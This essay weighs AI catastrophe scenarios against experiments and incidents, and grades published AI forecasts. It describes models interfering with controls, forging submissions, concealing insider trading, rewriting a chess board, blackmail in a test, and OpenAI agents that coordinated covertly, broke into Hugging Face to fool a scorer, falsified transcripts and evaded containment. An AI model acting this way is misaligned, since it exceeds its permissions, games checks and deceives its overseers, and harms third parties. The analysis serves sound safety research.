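Two of the seven jobs involved a shutdown. In one, a training run would soon end to save money, and in the other, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) was due to close. Both shutdowns threatened the task but not the model. The count for the virtual machine also includes cases in which a model forged or manipulated its submission without keeping the machine running. These results show that some models will interfere with controls to get work done, but they don't show that models try to survive.

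### Pressure from competitors

In scenario 2, competition leads companies to make their AI systems ruthless. The simulated fund included a mild form of this pressure. Some of the models that had to cut emissions read news about more successful rivals and emails from investors who wanted higher returns. With plainly worded instructions, these models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 on drift towards profit. When the instructions described cutting emissions as their one and only goal, the drift almost disappeared.

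Pressure in the opposite direction had a stronger effect. Models that had to maximise profit, and then read complaints about the environment, scored between 0.51 and 0.93. This fits poorly with scenario 2, in which business pressure corrupts the systems. However, Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models preferred protecting the environment or the environmental messages were more persuasive.

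They also noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to a model's training to be helpful, harmless and honest. An email arguing that higher returns would help pension funds was more effective than a blunt demand for profit. Scenario 2 involves the same kind of argument, but there AI systems use it to convince people that ruthless actions serve the greater good.

An earlier experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, which Summerfield and colleagues also discuss, comes closer to a company's AI breaking the law. A model managed a stock portfolio when a manager wrote that the company badly needed a better quarter and a colleague passed on inside information about a profitable trade. When the model reported to the manager, it sometimes concealed that it had used the tip. The researchers presented this as proof that the behaviour can occur and made no claim about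 how often it would.

In both experiments the pressure came from messages, and the models' weights stayed the same. The drives in scenario 2 come from training, as owners keep rewarding whatever earns money. To test that, researchers would have to train one group of models to outdo rivals and a similar group without rivals, then compare how often each group broke the rules. They would also have to run the test long enough to see whether a model that learned to bend small rules went on to break large ones. Neither experiment came close to reproducing the story's last steps, in which an AI hides weapons in household robots.

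### Self-copying and biology

The cyberattack in scenario 3 needs a system that can copy itself from machine to machine. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, measures abilities this requires, such as obtaining computing power, copying a model's weights out of a system and keeping the copy running. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite it as evidence that leading models can do such things when researchers prompt them or give them supporting software, but it does not measure how likely models are to do them unprompted.

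In Scenario 3, a government orders the attack, so the model doesn't need to start it unprompted. Evidence is missing for the next step, in which making smaller copies damages the limits on the attack. Tests of whether a model can make one copy don't show whether this would happen. To find out, researchers would have to let a system make several generations of smaller copies inside a sealed network and check whether the limits survived.

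The experiment closest to scenario 4 studied people as well as models. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt a set of biology laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

If the groups were about equal in size, four people in the AI group completed the sequence, compared with five in the other group. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices complete the sequence, but it had too few successes to detect a modest benefit.

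The result fits the view of the biologists Steinhardt consulted, who doubted that a good conceptual understanding of biology would be enough. But the terrorists in his scenario have doctorates, two years and a stolen specialised model. An expert might get more out of an AI than a novice, because she would know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of what later models can do.

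### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think that much of this kind of research repeats an old mistake. They focus on studies of "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people didn't intend) and compare them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

In early work that seemed extraordinary, a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to prove that apes could use language. He recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated begging for an orange, with no grammar. The field lost its funding after Terrace published.

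Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks proper comparison groups, doesn't clearly define what would count as scheming, and describes models in language that suits people. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and had to browse the web for the model.

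In another study they discuss, models played chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. They accept the o3 result as evidence of cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, so a model that simply played badly could meet it.

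The newer experiments rely less on anecdotes and make better comparisons. Arike and colleagues ran each test with 20 different random settings and compared it with undisturbed runs. The repeated token and the meaningless strings were attempts to rule out more ordinary explanations, much as Terrace did with Nim. In the office jobs, the condition with a permitted but useless shortcut served the same purpose. Menon and colleagues are more open to criticism, because their main test of inherited drift used the record of a single GPT-4o mini run. A different record might have produced more or less drift.

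Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues defined exactly which actions would count and had a program check for them. But they counted a wide range of behaviour, from taking credits to leaving hidden notes for a later session, and they acknowledge that some of it may not strictly fall under instrumental convergence. Their models also all had the same kind of goal, to finish an assigned job. Testing the instrumental convergence thesis would require giving models a wide variety of goals.

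The language has improved too, though unevenly. Arike and colleagues say that they study behaviour without making claims about what goes on inside the model, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues take a similar position. Menon and colleagues are less careful. When Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit after the edit to their instructions, Menon and colleagues suggested that the models either were unaware of the change or had made "an intentional choice" to abandon the new goal. The second explanation attributes intentions to the models that the test couldn't detect.

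Summerfield and colleagues also object to scenarios that push a model into misbehaving. They point out that when a model blackmailed an employee in an Anthropic experiment, the set-up had left it no other way to achieve its goal. The office jobs with a blocked route have the same weakness, and they account for 37 of the 86 shortcuts. But the models in those jobs could still admit that they hadn't finished, and in 173 of the 210 blocked runs they took no shortcut.

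How much this criticism matters depends on what the story is used for. Estimating how likely a catastrophe is requires knowing how often models misbehave in ordinary conditions, and a contrived scenario is a poor guide to that. A claim that something is possible requires only that a behaviour reliably occurs in some circumstances that could arise in real life. Even then, one striking transcript isn't enough. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out, which could be a mistake, so we would have to see a pattern before we called it cheating.

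Their argument is weaker for models that have a dangerous capability but no tendency to use it. They accept that such models pose some risk but consider it a different order of risk, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is reassuring in the physics story, where the user means no harm. But in scenarios 3 and 4, a government launching a cyberattack and a terrorist group give the orders, and a fully compliant model would help them do harm.

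A model may suspect that it is being tested, a problem that did not arise with the apes. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their transcripts for signs of this and found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that breaking the policy would mean failing an alignment test, and it followed the rules. In another, it suspected a test but took the shortcut anyway. The search could find only suspicions that a model had written in readable text, so the true number may be higher.

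## Incidents with real systems compared with the stories

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. In the laboratory experiments, models had only taken small shortcuts in made-up offices. The break-in is probably the closest real events have come to the physics story, although it resembles the middle of the story much more than the end.

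### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote the second with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use it to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

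Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the weakness didn't let anyone reach the data. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some found they could leave each other messages on a shared internal service. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

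The attack escalated on 11 July. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one machine to administrator access on several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

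The agents had quickly found a way to work out the hidden data for any task, and they could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly believed that OpenAI was running a second check, which would go through their records and fail any agent that had got the data in the wrong way. METR found that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool this check.

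METR had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. Getting information about the scorer or access to it was a reason for 97 agents, finding solutions or other agents' records for 89, and helping the other agents for 21. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%.

OpenAI offers the simpler explanation that the agents were looking for solutions to copy. However, METR found the two motives hard to separate, and under either explanation the agents were trying to get a passing score.

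### Comparison with the physics story

| Step in scenario 1 | What happened in July | Did the step occur? |
|---|---|---|
| A trained habit spreads to situations where nobody wanted it | Agents trained to collaborate through an official tool improvised their own channels | Probably |
| The agent runs unattended for weeks | Many agents ran for days | Partly |
| The habit overrides safety training | Agents often wrote that the attack was out of bounds, then carried on, but with reduced safeguards | Partly |
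| The agent breaks into outside computers for information | Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes |
| Many copies work together | About 1,200 agents shared a message board | Yes, but OpenAI had started the copies |
| The agent seizes hardware to run more and more copies | Agents used captured machines to get online, run commands and move files | No |
| The agent attacks power grids and networks to avoid shutdown | Nothing similar | No |
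| The agent defeats the human response | Hugging Face locked the agents out, and OpenAI later shut the models down | No |

The physics story begins with an ordinary request for information, while the agents in July were already taking a hacking test. Two earlier events fit the story's opening better, because the agents went beyond their permissions to look something up for tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents but had no internet access. OpenAI reports that the agent tried to break into the shared service to get online, and failed. A few days later, an agent that needed a protein database file found someone's exposed login token and used it to look for the file on Hugging Face.

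These cases partly answer the reader who couldn't see how a long record of searches would lead to hacking. The behaviour developed in small steps. When a file was missing, agents looked for other ways to reach it, which led them to the shared service, then to each other, and two months later to another company's servers. But no single agent took all of these steps, and the ones that reached those servers had a hacking task.

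OpenAI's explanation for the message board matches what Steinhardt calls an emergent drive. OpenAI had trained its models to divide up work using an official collaboration tool. It believes the models carried this skill over to situations where the tool was switched off, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents passing each other data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

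Unlike the physics agent, the agents in July didn't have to steal hardware for their copies, because OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them for the test. Steinhardt had also assumed that an AI would struggle to take over its developer's servers unnoticed. On 19 July, agents gained administrator-level control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, which set off an alarm. His assumption partly held, but stealing computers now looks less essential to the story than he thought.

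The agents' goal helps explain why the later steps didn't happen. An agent that has passed its test has no use for more computers, unlike the physics agent, which can always look for another fact. Some agents collected more than they clearly needed. Among the 100 agents that METR sampled, 66 were interested in shared infrastructure or login details, and agents often had only a vague hope of finding something useful. Like the office experiments, this is evidence that agents will pursue useful resources, but not that they would do so without limit.

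The agents also didn't try very hard to survive. Some volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs, because the results would help the others. Coordinators recruited agents that had little of their budget left, and told some that they had already ruined their chances of passing. Their position resembles that of the imaginary fact-collector that does best by stealing near the end, when it has little to lose. But an agent that cared only about its own task would have had no reason to take such risks for others, and some of the volunteers described their actions as altruistic.

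People stayed in control, though partly by luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators METR had identified in the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects an outside process shut them down. When Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, some simply waited for their access to come back.

Cleaning up afterwards was harder and resembled scenario 3, in which people fix every known weakness and the virus finds new ones. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over the shared service. It closed the gaps it knew about and wiped the messages, but agents were communicating again within a day of the tests restarting. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to get back in. OpenAI did switch the models off, which the people in scenario 3 could not do.

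### The test or the model?

The incident happened under unusual conditions, which may have caused it. The impossible tasks clearly mattered. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Blocking the official route had a similar but smaller effect in the office experiments.

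The missing safeguards also mattered. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to measure what the models could do at their best. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and has an interest in the result.

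Even if the figure is right, a low rate can still produce many attacks over enough runs. If 1 in 50 agents would attack without the safeguards, 1 in 5,000 would attack with them, so a million runs under equally bad conditions would produce 200 attacks. Most customers won't give an agent an impossible hacking task and leave it running for days, but a few might.

Containment failed as well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, for example, an alert led staff to agents using the shared service as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop.

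The agents had a reason to look for an opportunity because their tasks were impossible, and bad containment gave them one, but neither fact fully explains why so many took it. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% quickly joined in. Many agents acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

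A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and decided to avoid it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered the plan manipulative, although it was probably taking part in the hacking itself. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

The transcripts that METR quotes make it hard to believe that the models did not think of what they were doing as cheating. Fortune (2026) had raised that possibility in July, before these reports came out. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That still seems right, since the agents were seeking information and the damage was a side effect.

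Training partly explains the incident. OpenAI reviewed the training runs that contributed to it and found that cheating had increased over time. In one case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site that offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. A badly built test therefore can't explain the whole incident. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and saw the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

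### Motives and rates

We know the agents' motives only from what they wrote. METR's team had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors and often uncritically adopted the reviewed agent's point of view, and the team couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts while testing ways to fool the scorer. The false entries that METR found were small and obvious, but it could have missed subtler ones.

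To learn more about motive, researchers could give the same agents the same tasks in a sealed copy of the environment, truthfully tell half of them that nobody would check their records, and see whether those agents still attacked. METR couldn't run tests like this on the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

The investigation also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation should answer both questions and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

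A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the copy of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for setting "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that American officials get after a plane crash. METR, however, said that OpenAI had answered its questions openly and supplied more data when asked. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

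We can't calculate a rate from the 700 attackers either. METR's main set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board, so it leaves out agents that did their tasks without using it. METR gives the total number of agents only as tens of thousands. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, 3.5% joined the attack, but if it started 90,000, fewer than 1% did.

The 700 agents also did not decide independently. They mostly used the same model and read the same messages, and one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others, so they count as a single event in estimates of how often such attacks happen. If no agent had read the first few messages, perhaps none would have attacked Hugging Face.

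### Three other cases

The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests, in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be between 4% and 15%. The rate comes from hacking tests, so we can't apply it to an agent that books flights or collects physics facts. An unsanctioned action can also be much milder than a break-in.

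In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. This most resembles the runaway cyberattack in scenario 3, although the breaches were far more limited than a virus that nobody can stop. The case makes it harder to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as a problem with one company's model.

The closest case of resource acquisition would be ROME, an open-source agent built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Let It Flow* (2025) introduced ROME and describes training it on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks, using sandboxes with restricted network access. Some reports say that ROME used its training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. This would count as resource acquisition if the agent really did start mining without a task that called for it, because mining turns computing power into money.

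The strength of this case as evidence depends on the training logs. People who break into servers often use them to mine cryptocurrency, so the logs would have to show that the agent's own commands started the mining. They would also have to show what the agent was trying to do at the time, because an agent that tries every program it can find might start a mining program without seeking resources.

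## How earlier dated scenarios have fared

We can now compare three earlier forecasts with events. The final year covered by Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* is almost over. No AI in that scenario breaks into anyone's servers, but a surprising amount of the rest was right. More than half of the period that *AI 2027* describes in most detail has passed, as has nearly half the time between Steinhardt's forecast and the 2030 model it describes.

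### What 2026 looks like

Early in 2026, the magazine editor Clara Collier went through Kokotajlo's essay with him year by year. The table of the essay's main claims draws mostly on their conversation, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

| Year | Main claims | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies tune language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic. Programmers start to link models into "bureaucracies", in which one part calls on another. | Both happened, and people now call the second idea an agent framework. |
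| 2023 | The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers this within a year or so. Hype is "insane". | Broadly right. |
| 2024 | Nobody trains a much bigger model, and the hype fades. New factories ease the chip shortage. The United States and China fight over chips. AI propaganda spreads. | The chip fight had started in 2022. The shortage got worse, the hype continued, and propaganda spread much less than predicted. |
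| 2025 | Companies make models run for longer instead of making them bigger. AI matches human experts at the board game Diplomacy, and training on games leads to useful agents. | Models did run for longer, and agents arrived. But an AI had played Diplomacy well in 2022, and the agents came from training on coding, maths and web research. |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally work, and hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots. Political groups retreat into separate parts of the internet, each with its own AI censorship and propaganda. | The assistants arrived, and Kokotajlo now puts chatbot users in the billions. The internet didn't split up in this way. |

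The essay also mentions in passing that Kamala Harris wins the 2024 election. Kokotajlo had warned that he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from his story. He told Collier that reality came closer to it than he expected, and that he was lucky to get the exact years right.

For the years up to 2024 there is also a count, in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). The grader picked out 35 claims and rated each one:

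| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post's own totals for the last two columns are 8 and 6, which don't match its yearly figures.)

More than half of the claims were right, which is impressive for an essay published before ChatGPT. The share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before. The grader also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (common knowledge) to 5 (a prediction with no trend behind it). The claims Kokotajlo got wrong were all riskier ones, rated 3 or higher.

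But these grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*. The grader thought the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models was among the most impressive in the essay, but Collier listed it among the things that didn't happen, because companies did train some bigger models that year. Kokotajlo had also put the largest training run at about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The grader first compared this with a model that had used one-fourteenth as many, until a reader suggested one that had used 3 × 10²⁵.

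The grader had the impression that the essay's technical claims did better than its claims about society, and that it underestimated future AI capabilities. Both points are relevant to catastrophe stories, because their early steps are mostly technical while their endings depend heavily on how governments, companies and the public react.

Kokotajlo's biggest miss was his prediction that AI propaganda would reshape politics. He told Collier that he had basically missed on this, but that the effect might be exactly as large as he predicted without anyone realising it, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. That may be true, but a prediction shouldn't be counted as a success when nobody can see the evidence. In the end he agreed that he was probably just wrong.

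Kokotajlo challenged anyone who held his essay's errors against him to produce their own scenario from 2021 that was about as detailed and more accurate. This is a fair reply to someone who claims, with hindsight, that it was all obvious, but not to someone who thinks nobody can forecast five years of AI in such detail, because that person had a good reason not to try. We also don't need a rival scenario to see that the chip shortage didn't ease. But without one as a baseline, we can't tell how much better Kokotajlo did than another well-informed person would have done.

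The published essay ends in 2026 with nothing worse than censorship, propaganda and political deadlock. Kokotajlo later explained that AI took over the world in his draft of 2027. He found the takeover difficult and confusing to write, so he posted the earlier years first and never finished the rest. He suspected that many readers who thought advanced AI was more than twenty years away had accepted the story without noticing where it was heading. Even if every prediction in the published essay came true, that would not test the takeover he had planned for 2027.

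### AI 2027

*AI 2027* includes the catastrophe. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI systems to speed up its research while racing a Chinese rival. By early 2027 the systems have fully automated coding, and by the end of the year they are superintelligent and have goals that nobody intended. The story then splits into two endings, one where the race continues and one where it slows down.

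In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They compared the pace of real progress with each numerical prediction and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
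| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. For example, agents appeared, and companies found uses for them even though they were unreliable. A possible exception was the prediction that released models would no longer misbehave as badly as in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", although users had partly provoked it.

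The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, then across the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. Although they were grading their own predictions and had an incentive to report a higher figure, they chose the lowest of the three because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI systems can do.

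They had a harder choice of baseline for the coding time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from their April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had shown readers, which contained an error. Depending on the baseline, progress was therefore either on schedule or about a third slower than predicted. They added that if they had used their newer model in 2025, the result would have fallen somewhere in between.

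The blogger titotal had criticised the model's errors and, according to Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, thought the scenario had created a dangerous illusion of certainty. Sun raised that worry with Kokotajlo, who agreed that the chance of exactly this scenario was extremely small but expected it to broadly resemble what would happen. His reply answers the charge of overconfidence better than the charge that the model was faulty. A reader who saw the wrong curve in April 2025 was misled about what the model implied, whatever the authors said about their uncertainty.

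A reader's review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), also graded the scenario six months after it came out and found reality about a month behind. One of its examples is a test of ordinary computer use. In early October 2025, a system built on GPT-5 beat the score that *AI 2027* had projected for August. The scenario had appeared in April, so a result it expected within four or five months took six, which is 20% to 50% longer. A similar proportional delay would push a forecast for late 2027 into 2028.

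A year after publication, the *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 53 predictions: 14 confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. Its headline figure is that 27 of 53, or 51%, are on track or better. Excluding the "emerging" and not yet testable predictions raises this to 27 of 31, or 87%. Much depends on the "emerging" group, because a prediction that is slowly failing could stay in it for a long time.

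According to the tracker, some dangers were also arriving before the abilities expected to produce them. *AI 2027* was too slow on hacking. It describes a model that is very good at finding security holes in early 2027, but Anthropic reported about a year before that that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown ones on its own.

Both the delays and the surprises come partly from how the team wrote the story. They repeatedly asked what was most likely to happen next, and readers pointed out that this makes the total time too short. Suppose a scenario has five stages, each with a 60% chance of taking 4 months and a 40% chance of taking 12. A story that gives every stage its most likely length lasts 20 months. But the chance that all five stages are short is only 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Most likely, two of them are long and the total is 36 months. The story is therefore probably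 too short even if the author is right about the most likely length of each stage.

The team says the scenario was faster than their median forecast, though close to the year most of them thought most likely. This makes the scenario hard to grade, because if events move more slowly, the team can say they expected that.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's own forecasts have moved both later and earlier. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They revised this to mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. In April 2026, Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The team defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human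 software engineers than give it up. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again in August, and in November it announced in a headline that the "Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

The team has also said that revenue has moved further ahead of the scenario since the February grading. Their new forecast shows that they found progress in 2026 faster than they had expected at the start of the year, but it can't confirm their old forecast because it comes from the same people.

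### Steinhardt's 2030 model

Steinhardt's June 2023 forecast has no plot, which makes it easier to check one item at a time.

**Hacking.** He expected superhuman hacking by 2030. Claude Mythos Preview has found thousands of security holes, far more than a person could find in the same time, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Neither case shows AI beating the best human team at every kind of attack, which "superhuman" could still mean. But AI hacking is well ahead of his schedule, and the physics story and the runaway cyberattack both rely on it.

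**Mathematics.** Steinhardt expected that in 2030 a model would be better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, and she decided that her prediction had failed, though on a closer look she found this more ambiguous, as she writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Steinhardt's forecast still looks too cautious, because a careful forecaster was already considering top journals in 2026, a higher standard than the ordinary professional he chose for 2030.

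Steinhardt's coding forecast could be clearly correct or still undecided, depending on which kind of coding he meant. His evidence in 2023 came from programming contests and job-interview problems. Software engineers also have to work out what a customer wants and maintain old code, so a model could beat nearly everyone at contests years before it could replace a team. Kokotajlo's April forecast implies that he thought companies were still about two years from being able to do without their programmers.

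**Speed.** He predicted five times human speed, or about 1,900 words a minute. This was fairly likely to prove correct, because his range was very wide and GPT-4 had already reached about 540 when he published, so it needed only to become 3.5 times as fast in seven years. Words per minute have also become less informative, because newer models may write out a lot of reasoning before they answer, so even a very fast model can take a long time to finish.

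**Amount of work.** The figure of 1.8 million years is much harder to check. Steinhardt calculated it by asking how much text a company could generate with the computing power it had used to train its model. For GPT-3 that was about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. Human thought, on his estimate, runs at 380 words a minute, or about 505 tokens, so:

9 × 10¹¹ ÷ 505 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁹ minutes ≈ 3,400 years

The 2030 model needs about 530 times as much. To repeat the calculation for a 2026 model, we would need to know how much computing power it took to train and how much it uses per token, which companies keep private. Even Lifland and Kokotajlo couldn't rule out that somebody had trained a larger model than GPT-4.5 in 2025. OpenAI's July test shows that a company can run tens of thousands of agents at once, but we can't infer from this that one could run the million or more copies in the forecast.

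Steinhardt forecast that a million copies of a model would pool what they learn each day, which would require the model's weights to keep changing as it worked. In early 2026, Kokotajlo still listed that kind of continuous learning among the changes to come. The agents at Hugging Face did share discoveries, but by leaving each other messages, which is slower and fails if someone deletes them.

Steinhardt guessed that AI in 2030 would be able to work alone for several human-equivalent days. Some of OpenAI's agents ran for days in July, so they may already have matched that guess. But they spent much of that time on an attack nobody had asked for, when outside steering would have helped. Cotra had forecast how long a software task AI could handle in 2026, and by early March she thought her forecast had been too conservative.

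Three years on, the forecast has mostly erred by underestimating the pace of progress, at least on the items we can check. We can therefore no longer dismiss the vignettes on the grounds that models might never become such good hackers. Steinhardt's extra assumption of human-level planning is harder to assess, and the forecast did not cover whether a model would want to seize anything.

### How much a good score is worth

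Collier told Kokotajlo that his record made her nervous, because she found the second half of *AI 2027* implausible but he had been right before. He said that his record should change her mind by an amount that was "certainly not zero, but not infinite either".

We can be a little more precise. When we learn about a forecaster's good record, our odds of a takeover should change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(record if there will be a takeover) ÷ P(record if there won't)

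If the first five years would look the same with or without a later takeover, the two probabilities are equal and our odds shouldn't change. But a world where AI improves quickly is probably more dangerous than one where it stalls, so correctly predicting fast progress should count for something. Suppose such progress is twice as likely in a world heading for a takeover as in one that isn't. Someone who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would then move to 2 to 9, or about 18%. These numbers are invented, but only a much larger ratio would convince a sceptic.

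There are reasons to think the ratio is modest. A commenter on *sorenj's shortform* noted that events have so far only reached the part of *AI 2027* that was easy to predict, as its authors acknowledge. Kokotajlo told Collier that in his 2021 essay he had to foresee the steps from models that predict text to agents, while the steps still ahead in *AI 2027* include continuous learning, new kinds of model and an intelligence explosion. People can also agree about the near future and disagree about what follows. As Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out, somebody may expect advanced AI to take longer simply because they think test scores are a poor measure of it. This is a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize, and high test scores in 2026 can't settle which of them is right.

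The forecasters may also do well early on because they know the people building the technology. Kokotajlo told Sun that dozens of people could have written an equally accurate essay in 2021, but most were busy building AI or trying to make it safe. A critic in the discussion of *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* complained that someone who leaves OpenAI over safety probably still shares most of its views about which safety concerns are legitimate. If forecasters and companies expect the same next steps, some forecasts will come true because the companies carry them out. This advantage should disappear once the AI in the story does something no company planned.

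Vague claims are a separate problem. Lifland acknowledged in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that people who avoid taking a clear position are more likely to be right. "The hype is building", one of the 35 claims in Kokotajlo's essay, could hardly have failed in 2022. Stories also rarely come with probabilities, so a grader can't tell a confident mistake from a guess that the author added to keep the plot moving. With probabilities we could use the Brier score:

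(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Saying 50% every time always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who scores below that does better than a coin toss. Kokotajlo's essay can't be scored this way.

We can loosely compare Kokotajlo's essay with the State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts for the coming year. Of its 69 forecasts, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses, which gives a score of 57% with half credit for partial hits. Kokotajlo's essay scores 67% on the same basis for 2022 to 2024, although he was looking up to three years ahead. The comparison favours him, but the State of AI Report tries to make claims that can clearly fail, and a list with more claims like "the hype is building"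 would score higher.

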